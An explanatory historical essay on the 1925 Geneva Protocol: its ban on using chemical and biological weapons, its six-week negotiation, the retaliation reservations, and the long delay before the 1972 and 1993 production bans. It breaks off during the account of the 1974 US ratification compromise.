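# The 1925 Geneva Protocol: a quick ban on using chemical and biological weapons, and the seventy-year wait for bans on making them

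## What the Protocol banned and what it left legal

The Geneva Protocol is a one-page treaty of 17 June 1925 in which states promised one another not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war. Diplomats wrote it in six weeks at a conference on the arms trade, called in Geneva by the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. It is still in force, and the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, counts 147 parties (states that have accepted it as binding) as of June 2025. An unrelated 1924 agreement on settling disputes peacefully was also called the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, but it never took effect.

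The Protocol did not require any state to give up its chemical or biological weapons. A government could join it and still develop war gases, fill shells with them, store the shells and sell them abroad. International law forbade most armies to use such weapons but let them prepare fully to do so until the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned making, keeping and selling them.

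### Use, possession, production and transfer

A treaty can ban a weapon's use, possession, production or transfer. A ban on use forbids armies to fire or release the weapon in war. A ban on possession forbids them to keep it and usually requires them to destroy what they have. A ban on production covers manufacture and, in modern treaties, the development that comes before it. A ban on transfer stops sales and gifts to other countries. The Protocol bans use but leaves possession, production and transfer legal, whereas the conventions of 1972 and 1993 ban production and stockpiling. For this reason, the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, in *The Fight against Biological Weapons* (2026), places the Protocol closer to the law of war, which governs how armies fight, than to disarmament law, which governs what they own. The ministry has some authority on the subject because France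 keeps the original document and records which states join.

Outsiders can see use far more easily than production. A gas attack leaves casualties and witnesses on the other side, but a plant that makes war gas may look like any other chemical works, because many of the compounds also have ordinary industrial uses (specialists call them "dual use"). René Viviani, a French delegate to the League, concluded from this in 1920 that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, and that manufacture would be harder to stop for gas than for guns and ammunition. If he was right, a ban on use alone would achieve little. The delegates of 1925 assumed instead that they could ban use at once and leave the factories to a later disarmament conference.

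### The rules before 1925

Rules against poison in war are much older than gas weapons. France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed at Strasbourg in 1675 to stop using poisoned bullets, and in 1899 the first Hague Peace Conference banned poison and poisoned weapons in its code of land warfare without discussion. The delegates treated gas separately and argued about it at length. By then, according to Zanders's reconstruction, people thought of poison as natural and primitive, but saw asphyxiating gases as products of advanced chemistry that might even be more humane than other weapons. The American naval delegate made roughly that case. The United States refused to sign the gas declaration, and Britain then held back too because the text lacked consensus.

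The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, in the treaty collection of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), banned the states that joined it from using "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". It bound them only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying as soon as an outside state joined either side. The wording was also very narrow. It covered only one means of delivery, so an army could get the same result with another. In April 1915, outside the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let it drift onto the Allied trenches, without firing a projectile.

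By 1918 gas was a routine weapon on the Western Front, and senior command had left the decision to fire gas shells to officers in the field. The official British count, which Zanders cites, was 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom 6,062, or 3.3 per cent, died. After the war, defenders of chemical warfare emphasised this low death rate and presented gas as a weapon that wounds more than it kills. But documents declassified much later showed that the count left out whole categories of casualties, and nobody at the time had figures on long-term harm.

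The Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace settlement with Germany, went further than any earlier rule. Article 171 forbade the manufacture and import of poison gas in Germany, along with materials specially intended for making, storing or using it. Article 172 gave the German government three months to disclose how it had produced its wartime agents. Zanders identifies these as the first legal provisions to prohibit making and holding chemical weapons without qualification. This production ban came six years before the Protocol, but it bound only Germany. The Allies had shown no wish to accept such a ban themselves and kept their own chemical weapons programmes. They also dropped a British proposal for a right to inspect German factories.

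The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan discussed gas warfare again at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. Their experts advised against a ban because they thought an unscrupulous enemy might break it, nobody could supervise research, and growing peacetime demand for several of the gases made it impossible to restrict manufacture. They favoured protecting cities and other large groups of non-combatants while leaving armies and navies as lawful targets. The American delegation, relying on an advisory committee that represented public organisations, rejected this advice, and the conference adopted a general ban on using gas in war.

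That ban became Article V of a treaty signed on 6 February 1922, and it never took effect. A state that signs a treaty becomes a signatory, which signals that it intends to join. To become a party, it must also ratify the treaty, confirming its signature through whatever approval its constitution requires. Under Article VI of the Washington text, which the US State Department published as *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (1922), the treaty would take effect only once all five powers had deposited their ratifications. France disliked the treaty's articles on submarines and did not ratify, which also blocked the rule on gas, although all five governments had endorsed it. Five Central American states put an equivalent rule into a convention of 1923, which did enter into force, and the delegates at Geneva used Article V as their model two years later.

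### The Protocol's text, phrase by phrase

The English text, which appears in full in "The World and Japan" Database as *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), consists of a preamble, one operative sentence and some paragraphs on how states join. The preamble condemns the wartime use of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of any "analogous liquids, materials or devices". The drafters took this list from Article V, which had copied it almost word for word from Article 171 of Versailles. The preamble also states the aim of having the whole world accept the prohibition as part of international law.

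The operative sentence places duties on "the High Contracting Parties", the states that join. They take on a new duty only "so far as they are not already Parties to Treaties prohibiting such use", a reference to the Hague declaration and the Treaty of Versailles. "Such use" refers to the preamble's description of use in war, which in 1925 meant war between states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, observes in *Geneva Protocol* that the text implicitly excludes civil conflicts.

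The ban on chemical weapons itself takes three words: the parties "accept this prohibition". No verb in the sentence concerns making, keeping or selling.

Next, the parties "agree to extend this prohibition to the use of bacteriological methods of warfare", a clause Poland had asked for. The gas treaties that the Protocol builds on had not covered germs. This clause too banned only use, so a state could lawfully breed anthrax for a future war. The word "bacteriological" was also narrower than it needed to be, since it refers to bacteria. The title of the 1972 convention has the broader "Bacteriological (Biological) and Toxin Weapons".

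Last, the parties "agree to be bound as between themselves according to the terms of this declaration". The words "as between themselves" have had the largest consequences of any in the sentence. Zanders reads them as making the Protocol a contract. Each party owes its promise only to the other parties, so the promise does not protect a state that has stayed outside, a colony or an insurgent force. If one party breaks the contract by using gas against another, the victim is free to answer with gas, and may well have some at hand because the Protocol leaves stockpiles legal. Many governments spelled out this reading in reservations, the statements by which a state limits what it accepts on joining a treaty. The conventions of 1972 and 1993 instead use the words "never under any circumstances". Zanders explains in a book chapter with the same title as his longer study that a state joining them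 commits itself separately, whatever other states do.

The Protocol lacks three things that a modern reader would expect in an arms treaty: verification, penalties and a definition of the weapons. It provides no declarations, inspections or other means for parties to check on one another. It also sets no penalty for violations, although there was a precedent for one. Under the Washington treaty, anyone who broke its rules on attacking merchant ships could be tried as if for piracy, though the treaty attached nothing similar to its article on gas. The Protocol's phrases "other gases" and "analogous liquids" leave open whether tear gas counts, and governments later disagreed about this. The loose wording did have one advantage over the Hague text of 1899, since it covered future gases and new ways of spreading them.

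The Protocol bound each state from the day it deposited its own ratification, towards every other state that had done the same, so no single government could hold up the rest as France had done with the Protocol's predecessor, the Washington treaty. Reference works therefore disagree about when the Protocol began. The Dutch Treaty Database gives 10 May 1926, when France became the first signatory to ratify. Zanders and most other accounts give 8 February 1928, the designated day of general entry into force. The arrangement also let a signatory stay outside for as long as it liked. Japan and the United States both signed in 1925, but Japan did not become a party until 1970, and the United States until 1975.

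The gaps in membership matter less today. Nearly all scholars now regard the Protocol's ban on use as customary international law, meaning rules that bind every state because states in general follow them and treat them as law. Banning production and stockpiling still required new treaties.

### The dates and the intervals

| Date | Event | Years since the Protocol's signature |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 1925 | States sign the Protocol | 0 |
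| 8 February 1928 | Protocol enters into general force | 2.6 |
| 10 April 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature | 46.8 |
| 26 March 1975 | Biological Weapons Convention enters into force | 49.8 |
| 13 January 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention opens for signature | 67.6 |
| 29 April 1997 | Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force | 71.9 |
| 7 July 2023 | Destruction of declared chemical stockpiles ends | 98.1 |

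"Seventy years" is a round figure for chemical weapons. States could first sign a ban on making and keeping them 67.6 years after the Protocol, and the ban became binding after 71.9 years. For biological weapons, the wait was about 47 years to signature and 50 to entry into force. The Protocol covered both kinds of weapon in one sentence, yet the bans on producing them opened for signature almost 21 years apart. Anyone who blames the Protocol for the whole delay, or credits it with the outcome, would need to account for that difference. The intervals measure only elapsed time, which included a world war and most of the Cold War.

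The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW (2023), which carries out the 1993 convention, confirmed on 7 July 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile. This was also the last of the stocks declared by any party. Declared stocks are only those that their owners reported, so hidden stocks may still exist. No comparable date exists for biological weapons, because the 1972 convention has no verification measures and, according to the French ministry, compliance depends on the good faith of the parties.

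Did the quick, narrow ban of 1925 bring bans on production and stockpiling closer, or did it help governments delay them? What does the answer imply for early pledges on artificial intelligence that would restrict one use of a system but not its development or possession?

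## How delegates agreed the text in six weeks

Whether the Protocol delayed a ban on production depends partly on what else governments might have agreed in 1925. The conference that opened in Geneva on 4 May was called to supervise the international arms trade, not to discuss gas. The United States proposed an amendment to the conference's draft treaty. Most other delegations thought the amendment unworkable, but the Protocol grew out of it.

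### An amendment to an arms-trade treaty

The League called the conference to replace an arms-trade convention that the victors of the First World War had signed at Saint-Germain in 1919. That convention lapsed because the United States refused to ratify it and other governments had been waiting for the Americans. To bring the United States in this time, the League's planners stipulated that the new treaty should avoid any clause the Americans might find hard to ratify.

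The new treaty was meant to require licences for arms exports and make the trade public. One speech on the conference's purpose survives in a British India Office file, the Qatar Digital Library's *File 1355/1917 Pt 6 'Arms Traffic Convention'* (1925). The speaker said the direct aim was not to reduce armaments, a problem he left for the future, nor even to reduce the trade in them. A ban on producing gas would have gone far beyond the treaty's aim.

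Forty-four delegations attended, and the Americans had unusual influence among them. India's two delegates thought the others would concede a great deal wherever the Americans stood firm, because everyone remembered what had happened to the 1919 convention. In their report, which appears in the Qatar Digital Library's *League of Nations, Conference for the Supervision of the International Trade* (1925), they called Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the American team, "perhaps the dominating figure" of the conference. Burton usually spoke when the Americans wanted to overcome opposition, and left graceful concessions to his deputy, Hugh Gibson.

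Burton announced on 5 May that he would raise the subject of poison gas, and two days later he read out a draft. It condemned the use of gas in words borrowed from the unratified Washington treaty of 1922 and committed the parties to prohibit exports of gas intended for war. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, the head of the Polish delegation, immediately asked the conference to cover bacteriological warfare as well. Hungary, which the peace settlement had barred from possessing chemical weapons, wanted an exemption for protective equipment.

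### Why the export ban failed

Before he read out his draft, Burton had warned of two difficulties, both of which later defeated it. One was how to tell a war gas from an industrial chemical. The delegates had dealt with a similar problem for firearms by sorting them into lists, with different rules for hunting guns and army rifles. Lists did not work for chemicals, because the same compound could be used to make dyes or fill shells, and chemists kept discovering new ones. The conference's Military Committee concluded that it was "practically impossible to discriminate" between the two kinds of product.

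The Americans tried to solve this with a new draft on 23 May, which covered only gases "exclusively designed or intended" for military operations. Read strictly, the draft would have exempted chlorine, the gas used at Ypres in 1915, because industry used it too. A looser reading would have required export officials to know what the buyer meant to do with the gas. Later negotiators did define chemical weapons by their purpose, a rule called the general purpose criterion, but in 1925 nobody had worked out how to apply such a rule at a border.

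The other difficulty was that an export ban would have stopped a country without a chemical industry from buying gas, while a neighbour with large chemical works could go on making it. General de Marinis of Italy argued that a trade ban was therefore worth far less than a promise by all states not to use gas, and would be harmful without that promise. Countries that could not buy gas might also decide to build their own plants, the opposite of what the League wanted. Admiral de Souza e Silva of Brazil suggested that the arms-trade treaty would need a companion treaty on private arms manufacture.

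British officials reached much the same view in private. In a telegram to the War Office on 20 May, Lowe (1925), in *File 1355/1917 Pt 6 'Arms Traffic Convention'*, predicted that the export ban would not affect the eventual use of gas, would expose non-producing countries to an unscrupulous enemy, and would "interfere seriously with legitimate commerce". Britain had a chemical industry to protect, so concern for these countries was probably not its only motive.

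These objections explain why the Protocol left sales of gas legal. Small states in 1925 wanted to keep the right to import gas so that they could retaliate if an enemy broke the ban on using it.

### The plan to postpone

The Legal Committee had to settle a separate question, whether gas was already illegal, because the draft treaty allowed governments to license arms exports only if international law did not forbid the use of the weapons concerned. Its members could not agree. Zoltán Baranyai of Hungary argued that the Treaty of Versailles already barred all its parties, not only Germany, from using gas. Titus Komarnicki, the Polish legal adviser, regarded the Washington text as a moral condemnation that had yet to become law.

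On 20 May the committee returned the question with three options. The conference could put an export ban in the treaty, state in the treaty that international law prohibited the use of gas, or make that declaration in the Final Act (the formal record of the conference's results) or a separate document. The committee listed Hungary's exemption as a fourth item. The delegates eventually produced a separate document, but the General Committee, the main negotiating body, asked its military experts to examine only the export ban and the Hungarian exemption.

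The Military Committee debated them from 25 to 27 May. Its members agreed almost unanimously that a trade ban had little value without a ban on use, but they also thought their governments had not instructed them to accept one on use. A Reuters report in the Evening Post's *Poison and Germs* (1925) noted that Germany made a good impression by offering to sign a convention against gas. Germany gave up little by offering, since the Treaty of Versailles had already forbidden it to make or import poison gas.

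The committee had no mandate to act, so it looked for a later occasion. Komarnicki proposed that governments empower their delegates to ban the use of gas and germs at a forthcoming League conference on arms manufacture. Britain and Italy preferred a special conference, partly because of the Soviet Union, which had declined to come to Geneva. De Marinis thought it would almost certainly stay away from talks on manufacture but might attend talks on gas alone. Gibson offered a text banning both use and trade, though he admitted that parts of it lay outside the committee's competence. The committee unanimously recommended a special conference "at an early date", but the Americans and the Swiss reserved the right to reopen the matter.

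At this point even the American government was considering something weaker than the Protocol. In a telegram of 3 June, *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Burton)*, Frank Kellogg suggested a resolution expressing the hope that states would prohibit exports of war gas. Burton could add that any country was free to join the gas article of the Washington treaty on its own, though that treaty was not yet in force. Kellogg feared these proposals might not be enough. He wanted to keep the initiative in American hands and promised to ask President Calvin Coolidge whether he would call a conference himself.

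### Five days in June

Colonel Lohner of Switzerland spoke on 5 June before de Marinis could present the Military Committee's report. He complained that the committee's text only stated an intention to prohibit gas later. He argued that the conference could go further and recognise that a binding prohibition already existed. But his own resolution also left the treaty for later, calling for efforts to conclude a universal convention as soon as possible.

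Burton then proposed to skip the later conference and have the more than forty states present write a text immediately. They could base it on the gas article of the Washington treaty and leave it open for others to sign. If they could not act, Coolidge was prepared to call his own conference. A press cable in the Hawera Star's *Arms Conference* (1925) reported this as an ultimatum that America would invite the world to Washington unless the delegates drew up a protocol immediately.

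Norway and France had doubts because they wanted the League to abolish war, not regulate its methods, but Norway said it would not stand in the way. Delegates adopted Burton's proposal at the end of the sitting. Some later summaries differ. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) credits France with suggesting that delegates negotiate a protocol. Zanders, whose more detailed account draws on the League's minutes, attributes the decisive proposal to Burton and places France among the doubters that day.

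The drafting committee had a text ready by the next day, and Onslow (1925), a British delegate, cabled it to London on 7 June. The text repeated the Washington wording almost unchanged and left out any ban on trade. The General Committee discussed it on 8 June and unanimously adopted the final version on 10 June.

### Poland's amendment

The draft that Onslow cabled to London did not mention bacteriological weapons. Sosnkowski pointed this out on 8 June, politely suggested that a misunderstanding might be to blame, and argued at length for restoring the reference to them. He said that germ weapons were easier and cheaper to produce than gas, and that a state could make them in complete secrecy. Gas usually dispersed quickly, he argued, but an epidemic would grow, and the army that started it could not confine it to a chosen area. He warned that a single agent with a small container of cultures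 might do incalculable damage far behind the front.

Burton replied that his instructions did not cover the subject but that he had enough authority to accept at once. No delegation objected. The ban on biological warfare entered the text after one speech and a short reply. The delegates did not discuss what a "bacteriological method" was or how anyone would prove its use. If anyone had proposed a production ban, Sosnkowski's remarks about secrecy would have been a strong argument that it was not feasible.

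Historians have wondered why Poland cared so much. Many Polish records disappeared in the Second World War, so Zanders infers the country's motives from its circumstances. Poland suffered more than 400,000 cases of typhus between 1916 and 1923, with over 140,000 deaths, and Sosnkowski had led troops during the epidemics. The country lay between Germany and Soviet Russia and wanted every assurance it could get. Polish officials also very probably knew of a German sabotage plan from the First World War, which came to light when Romania found anthrax and glanders cultures at the German legation in Bucharest. The historian Christopher Blackburn argues that the Bolsheviks deliberately spread typhus in Poland. Zanders doubts this because contemporary reports describe armies and refugees carrying the disease west but do not show that anyone meant to infect the Poles.

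### Why the delegates could agree so quickly

The five governments that met at Washington had already signed the same wording in 1922, so the strongest military powers at the conference had little left to negotiate. The familiar wording also helped delegates get authority to sign, because a government could approve a sentence it had approved before much more easily than it could judge a new one. On 27 May the Military Committee reported that delegates had no authority to promise not to use gas, yet many of them signed such a promise three weeks later.

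The drafters also avoided arguments about definitions by copying the sentence. The export ban had failed because customs officers would have needed to know, for example, whether a drum of chlorine was a weapon before it left port. Banning only use mostly removed this problem, since chlorine released over a trench is plainly a weapon. Only a few hard cases remained, such as tear gas.

The text also did not provide for inspections or require any army to give up weapons. Governments could therefore sign without exposing their factories or changing their military plans. The Otago Daily Times' *Chemical Warfare* (1925), a New Zealand editorial printed four days before the signing, said that only a war could test such an agreement. It predicted that the powers would keep their chemical warfare services "openly or otherwise", and the Protocol allowed them to do so openly.

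American pressure also helped. Coolidge's offer meant that after a refusal, the United States would take up the subject and the League would look idle. Governments had another reason not to hesitate, because the conference's Protocol of Signature, in the Qatar Digital Library's India Office file, let a state sign any or all of the conference's agreements at any date before 30 September 1926. A government that disliked the arms-trade rules could still accept the ban on gas. The British Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament in July 1925 that twenty-five states had signed, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 27 July 1925 vol 187 c44W* (1925).

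### The slow years before 1925

The speed of the agreement looks less impressive given the five years that preceded it. In July 1920, Britain asked the League's military advisers about poison gas. According to Zanders, they replied that gas was cruel, but no more so than certain other methods if armies used it only against combatants. They thought that limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The League's Council, where the great powers had permanent seats, condemned poison gas and asked the same advisers to study how to control its production, but no controls followed.

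In 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, proposed instead that scientists publish all their research on war gases, so that no country could gain an advantage from secrecy. The Assembly voted unanimously to have a commission study the idea. The commission later considered extending the Washington gas rule to all League members, but dropped this because the treaty was not yet in force and the United States had not circulated it. The commission's last product was a report by chemists and bacteriologists on the likely effects of future chemical and biological warfare. In 1924 the Assembly asked the Council to consider publishing the report, but the League never officially released it, and Zanders knows of no government that did.

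By then the only new gas treaty in force was the regional one in Central America. Zanders emphasises on his website, The Trench, that no worldwide text had replaced the defunct Hague declaration of 1899. The Protocol came more than six and a half years after the armistice, and its key phrases were six years old. The drafting was fast, taking five days once the delegates had decided to have a text. The political process as a whole was not fast, and neither was most of the conference, since the delegates spent the first month on an export ban that they abandoned.

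### The realistic alternative

Without Burton's proposal of 5 June, the conference would most likely have adopted either the Military Committee's resolution or the Swiss one. Both left the treaty to a later meeting, and the plans for that meeting were for a ban on use. Komarnicki's draft contained the phrase "the absolute prohibition of the use of toxic gases", and the Anglo-Italian text was essentially the same. Coolidge's conference would presumably have started from the Washington article, which had the same scope. In Zanders's account, no delegation proposed that all states stop making gas. In June 1925 the delegates were therefore choosing between banning use immediately and trying again to ban it later.

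A later conference might have been more ambitious, but little in the record of 1920 to 1925 suggests that it would have been. Military experts had already rejected limits on production twice, at the League and at Washington, and the dual-use problem would have been just as hard in 1926. Still, Komarnicki had wanted to attach the subject to talks on arms manufacture, where somebody would probably have raised the production of gas. Several delegates already saw that only general disarmament would protect countries without a chemical industry. If the Soviet Union had attended, one of the main objections to giving up stocks would have been somewhat weaker.

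The delegates expected to return to chemical and biological weapons at a general disarmament conference, which is partly why they called their text a protocol and not a treaty. After the signing, League committees kept studying the technical questions from Geneva, and in 1933 Britain proposed a draft disarmament treaty that included an early form of the general purpose criterion. The delegates gave up a special conference that might never have met, and it is hard to show that they gave up anything else.

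### The treaty that was supposed to matter

The conference's main product was a treaty on the arms trade, the Arms Traffic Convention, which delegates signed on the same day as the Protocol. It was much more ambitious than the Protocol. It sorted weapons into categories, with different controls for each, and set stricter rules for "special zones" that included the Persian Gulf.

Delegates had to bargain over each of these provisions. Onslow reported on 18 May that the Americans now refused any general restriction on exports in category 2, even a declaration that the goods were not for warlike use. On 5 June, the day of the decisive debate on gas, Onslow was still trying to settle how to treat aircraft. Italy and Japan strongly opposed including them, and the Italians hesitated over publishing figures on the trade.

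The convention needed fourteen ratifications to take effect. It had still not taken effect nine years later, when Norman Davis asked, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, whether the Senate might approve it before the session ended. The Senate approved it in June 1934, on the condition that it would not apply to the United States until it was in force for nine other named powers, including Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. Anthony Eden explained this condition to Parliament in Hansard's *HC Deb 20 June 1934 vol 291 cc356-7* (1934).

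That condition made the American ratification almost useless. In a note of 30 August 1935, the French government declined to count it towards the fourteen until the nine powers had joined (US State Department, 1935). According to another US State Department record, a French official had told the American embassy that the League's Secretariat read the rule as requiring fourteen ratifications without reservation. The convention never entered into force.

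The proposal to ban gas exports failed for much the same reason as the arms-trade treaty of 1919: governments did not want to restrict their own exporters until their competitors had done the same. The Protocol did not restrict exports. Its narrow scope was not enough by itself, since the Washington gas article had been just as narrow and had still failed. But the delegates of 1925 also put their ban in a separate document, so disputes over submarines or arms exports could not hold it up.

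## How reservations turned the ban into a promise not to strike first

Governments could attach conditions when they ratified the Protocol, and many did. France did so in May 1926, and Britain, the Soviet Union and several dozen other states followed with much the same wording. These conditions kept the ban on attacking with gas but dropped most of the ban on answering an attack with it.

### The French formula

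The French reservation has a retaliation clause and a clause that limits France's promise to states that have joined the Protocol. The second clause changed little, because the Protocol's words "as between themselves" already had that effect.

The retaliation clause changed much more, because it ends the promise towards any enemy whose armed forces, or whose allies' armed forces, break the ban. Anders Boserup analysed such clauses in *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), a legal study of chemical and biological warfare (CBW) from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Unlike the old Hague rules, the French formula let a state outside the treaty join the fighting without affecting anyone's obligations. The promise lapsed only after somebody used the forbidden weapons first, and then only between the reserving state and its enemies.

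Boserup also thought the formula was incoherent. The parties-only clause treats the ban as a bargain among the states that joined, but the retaliation clause applies even when a state that never joined uses gas first, as though that state had broken a rule it never accepted.

The words about allies cover both the victim's allies and the violator's. Suppose France and Belgium are fighting two allied enemies, and one of them gasses Belgian troops. The clause frees France to use gas on both enemies, even though no French soldier has been gassed and one of the enemies has kept its word. Boserup saw some merit in this, since members of an alliance have a strong reason to restrain one another if a gas attack by one exposes them all to retaliation. But he saw an equally obvious danger that once anyone used gas, its use would spread through both coalitions. He also doubted that a state could lawfully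 punish an enemy's ally that had done nothing to support the violation.

### More than ordinary retaliation

Even without a reservation, a state could respond to a gas attack with gas. The laws of war already recognised reprisals, in which the victim of an illegal act commits one of its own to force the enemy to obey the law again. A reprisal has to bear some proportion to the original offence. The laws of war also recognised reciprocity, which lets a state disregard a rule only to the extent that its enemy has disregarded it.

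The retaliation clause has no such limits. According to SIPRI's study, a gas attack ends a reserving state's promise to the attacker for the rest of the war, so responding with gas is not a violation that needs an excuse. Taken literally, the clause would let both sides use gas against each other on any scale until the war ended, after a single illegal barrage. Boserup argued that the law would not allow this, since a reservation has to be compatible with the purpose of the treaty. He thought the clause gave states little more than the right of reprisal they already had. But he made this legal argument in the 1970s, and nothing in the wording of the reservations would have suggested it to a general staff in 1930.

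When the Netherlands ratified the protocol in October 1930, it made a narrower reservation, keeping the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with chemical weapons but not biological ones. The United States adopted the same distinction in 1975. According to the treaty history hosted by NTI, both countries thus promised never to use biological weapons against another party under any circumstances.

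Boserup was more sceptical about the American version. He argued that if states have a right to respond to a biological attack with biological weapons, that right comes from the general law of reprisals. A government would have to renounce it expressly; omitting it from a reservation is not enough. He accepted that the Dutch distinction was real in 1930, when the treaty was the main source of the ban.

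### Who owed what to whom

The effect of ratification dates and reservations is easiest to see in particular wars. The dates below for Ethiopia, China, Germany and Britain come from an American list of parties to the Protocol.

| States and year | Position under the Protocol | What each owed the other | After a first gas attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935 | Italy a party from 3 April 1928, Ethiopia from 18 September 1935; no reservations | Not to use gas or germs | Victim may retaliate within the limits of reprisal and reciprocity |
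| Japan and China, 1937 | Japan a signatory only; China a party from 7 August 1929 | Nothing | Protocol does not apply |
| Britain and Germany, 1940 | Britain a party from 9 April 1930, with both French clauses; Germany from 25 April 1929, with no reservation | Not to use gas or germs first | Promise lapses between them |
| United States and Japan, 1942 | Both signatories only | Nothing | Protocol does not apply |

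Ethiopia joined the Protocol about two weeks before Italy invaded. Its accession may have become binding slightly later, because accessions took effect when France notified the other parties, but Ethiopia was a party before the Italian gas attacks began. Neither country had made a reservation, so Italy was bound by the full ban in its war with Ethiopia. Ethiopia had no gas, so its right to retaliate had no practical value.

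China had accepted the ban without conditions but could not invoke the Protocol against Japan, so any legal limit on Japanese forces had to come from older treaties or custom. The same was true between Japan and the United States, although the American government made up for this with a policy statement on 8 June 1943, in which President Franklin Roosevelt declared that the general opinion of civilised mankind had outlawed these weapons.

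A reservation changed the legal position only between Britain and Germany. Germany had made none, but it could probably invoke Britain's reservation against Britain. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which later codified treaty law, provides that a reservation changes both sides' obligations to the same extent.

The British reservation's reference to an enemy's allies made even this simple case unstable. After December 1941 Japan was Germany's ally and China was Britain's, and Japanese troops were using gas in China. Read literally, the reservation released Britain from its promise to Germany, although Germany had not used gas on any battlefield and Japan had never joined the Protocol. Britain did not use gas against Germany on this ground, so political and military calculation evidently mattered more than the exact wording.

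### Why the right to retaliate justified an arsenal

The right to retaliate with gas is useful only to a state that has gas. A government that waited until the first attack to build plants and fill shells might lose the war before it could respond. Any general staff that took the reservation seriously could therefore ask for stocks, delivery systems and trained troops, all of which were lawful under the Protocol. The League's military advisers had reasoned similarly as early as 1920. According to Zanders, they wanted permission to study the use of gas so that armies could prepare for an enemy who used it illegally.

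The treaty set no penalties, so the most immediate deterrent to a violator was fear of retaliation in kind. A war ministry could therefore present its gas shells as the means of enforcing the ban. This argument had some force between two well-armed powers, but it left countries without gas, such as Ethiopia, unprotected and gave them a reason to acquire some.

Preparations for retaliation look the same as preparations for attack, so a foreign observer who learned of a new mustard gas plant could not tell which its owner intended. The owner's reservation was consistent with either purpose. If the reserving states had promised never to use gas, they could still legally have stored it, but they would have had much more trouble explaining why.

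### The Senate's refusal to act

The White House supported ratification, and the Senate had approved the Washington treaty, which contained a nearly identical article on gas, without a dissenting vote. One possible reason for the Senate's different response to the Protocol, according to the history hosted by NTI, is that the American delegation at Washington had included a senator, while Burton, who led the delegation at Geneva, was a member of the House of Representatives.

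The treaty's opponents were also much better organised. Brigadier General Amos Fries, head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service since 1920, led the campaign. The online exhibit *U.S. Ratification Failure* lists his allies as the chemical industry, the American Chemical Society and several veterans' groups. The American Legion opposed ratification even though many veterans had lived through gas attacks. Its legislative committee called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare" and said it ended wars quickly.

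The campaigners also argued that a ban would leave the country unprepared, and that forbidding a weapon everyone knew how to make was useless. The Protocol's terms weakened both arguments, because the United States could have ratified with the French reservation and kept the Chemical Warfare Service, its factories and its right to retaliate. Fries and the industry still had institutional reasons to resist, since it is harder to fund and promote a weapon that the country has promised not to use first.

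The full Senate never voted on the Protocol, but accounts differ on where it stalled. According to *U.S. Ratification Failure*, it got stuck in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to NTI's history, the committee reported it favourably, but the lobbying kept it from a floor vote. In 1949 the Senate sent the Protocol back to President Harry Truman along with other old treaties.

### Tear gas and herbicides

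The United States was not yet a party to the Protocol when its forces used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. At the United Nations in 1966, Hungary accused the United States of violating a ban that Roosevelt had promised to respect. The American delegation replied that the Protocol did not apply to non-toxic gases or herbicides. The General Assembly avoided the question and adopted a softened resolution that called on all states to observe the Protocol's "principles and objectives".

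The treaty's loose wording supported both sides of the dispute over whether it covered tear gas. The English phrase "other gases" could mean any gas. The French title in the United Nations Treaty Series has *similaires* where the English has "other", which suggests gases that resemble the poisonous ones. Both language versions are authentic. Britain had declared in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas. In 1970 its foreign secretary maintained that position but exempted CS, the agent American troops were using, arguing that it was harmless to humans.

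Herbicides raised a different problem, because they were unknown in 1925 and the drafters cannot have had them in mind. American forces also used both tear gas and herbicides to support other weapons and seldom as weapons by themselves. According to NTI's history, the merits are unclear, but tear gas used with gunfire can lead to casualties at once, while defoliating a forest does so over time. Boserup argued more firmly in SIPRI's study that the parties had clearly shown that they intended to ban every chemical and biological method of warfare aimed at people, and probably all other such methods too.

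In 1969 the UN secretary-general, U Thant, asked governments to affirm that the ban covered all chemical and biological agents. Twenty-one countries put a resolution to that effect before the General Assembly, which passed it by 80 votes to 3. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against, and 36 states abstained, including Britain and France. The vote showed that most governments favoured the broad reading, but it did not settle the law, because the Assembly cannot issue binding interpretations of treaties and two of the abstainers were among the Protocol's most important parties.

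Boserup pointed out how this dispute over tear gas could trigger the reservations. A state that regarded tear gas as lawful might use it in good faith, and an enemy that regarded it as forbidden could treat this as a first violation and consider itself free to use nerve gas. Under a treaty without reservations, the same disagreement would at most have justified a proportionate reply.

Japan ratified the Protocol in May 1970, almost 45 years after signing it. Its foreign minister told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides. Japan was the first militarily significant state to join after the argument over what the Protocol covered began, and its adoption of the narrow reading was a success for the Americans.

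### The compromise of 1974

President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that he would send the Protocol back to the Senate. In the same statement, he renounced biological weapons altogether and the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals. He submitted the Protocol in August 1970 with a reservation allowing chemical retaliation and a separate understanding that the treaty did not apply to riot-control agents or herbicides. The administration needed the understanding because a reservation on these agents would have implied that the treaty covered them.

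The Foreign Relations Committee would not accept the understanding. Its chairman, J. William Fulbright, preferred to wait until the United States could ratify without restrictive interpretations. The committee also held back the new Biological Weapons Convention, so the disagreement over tear gas delayed American membership of a much stronger treaty as well.

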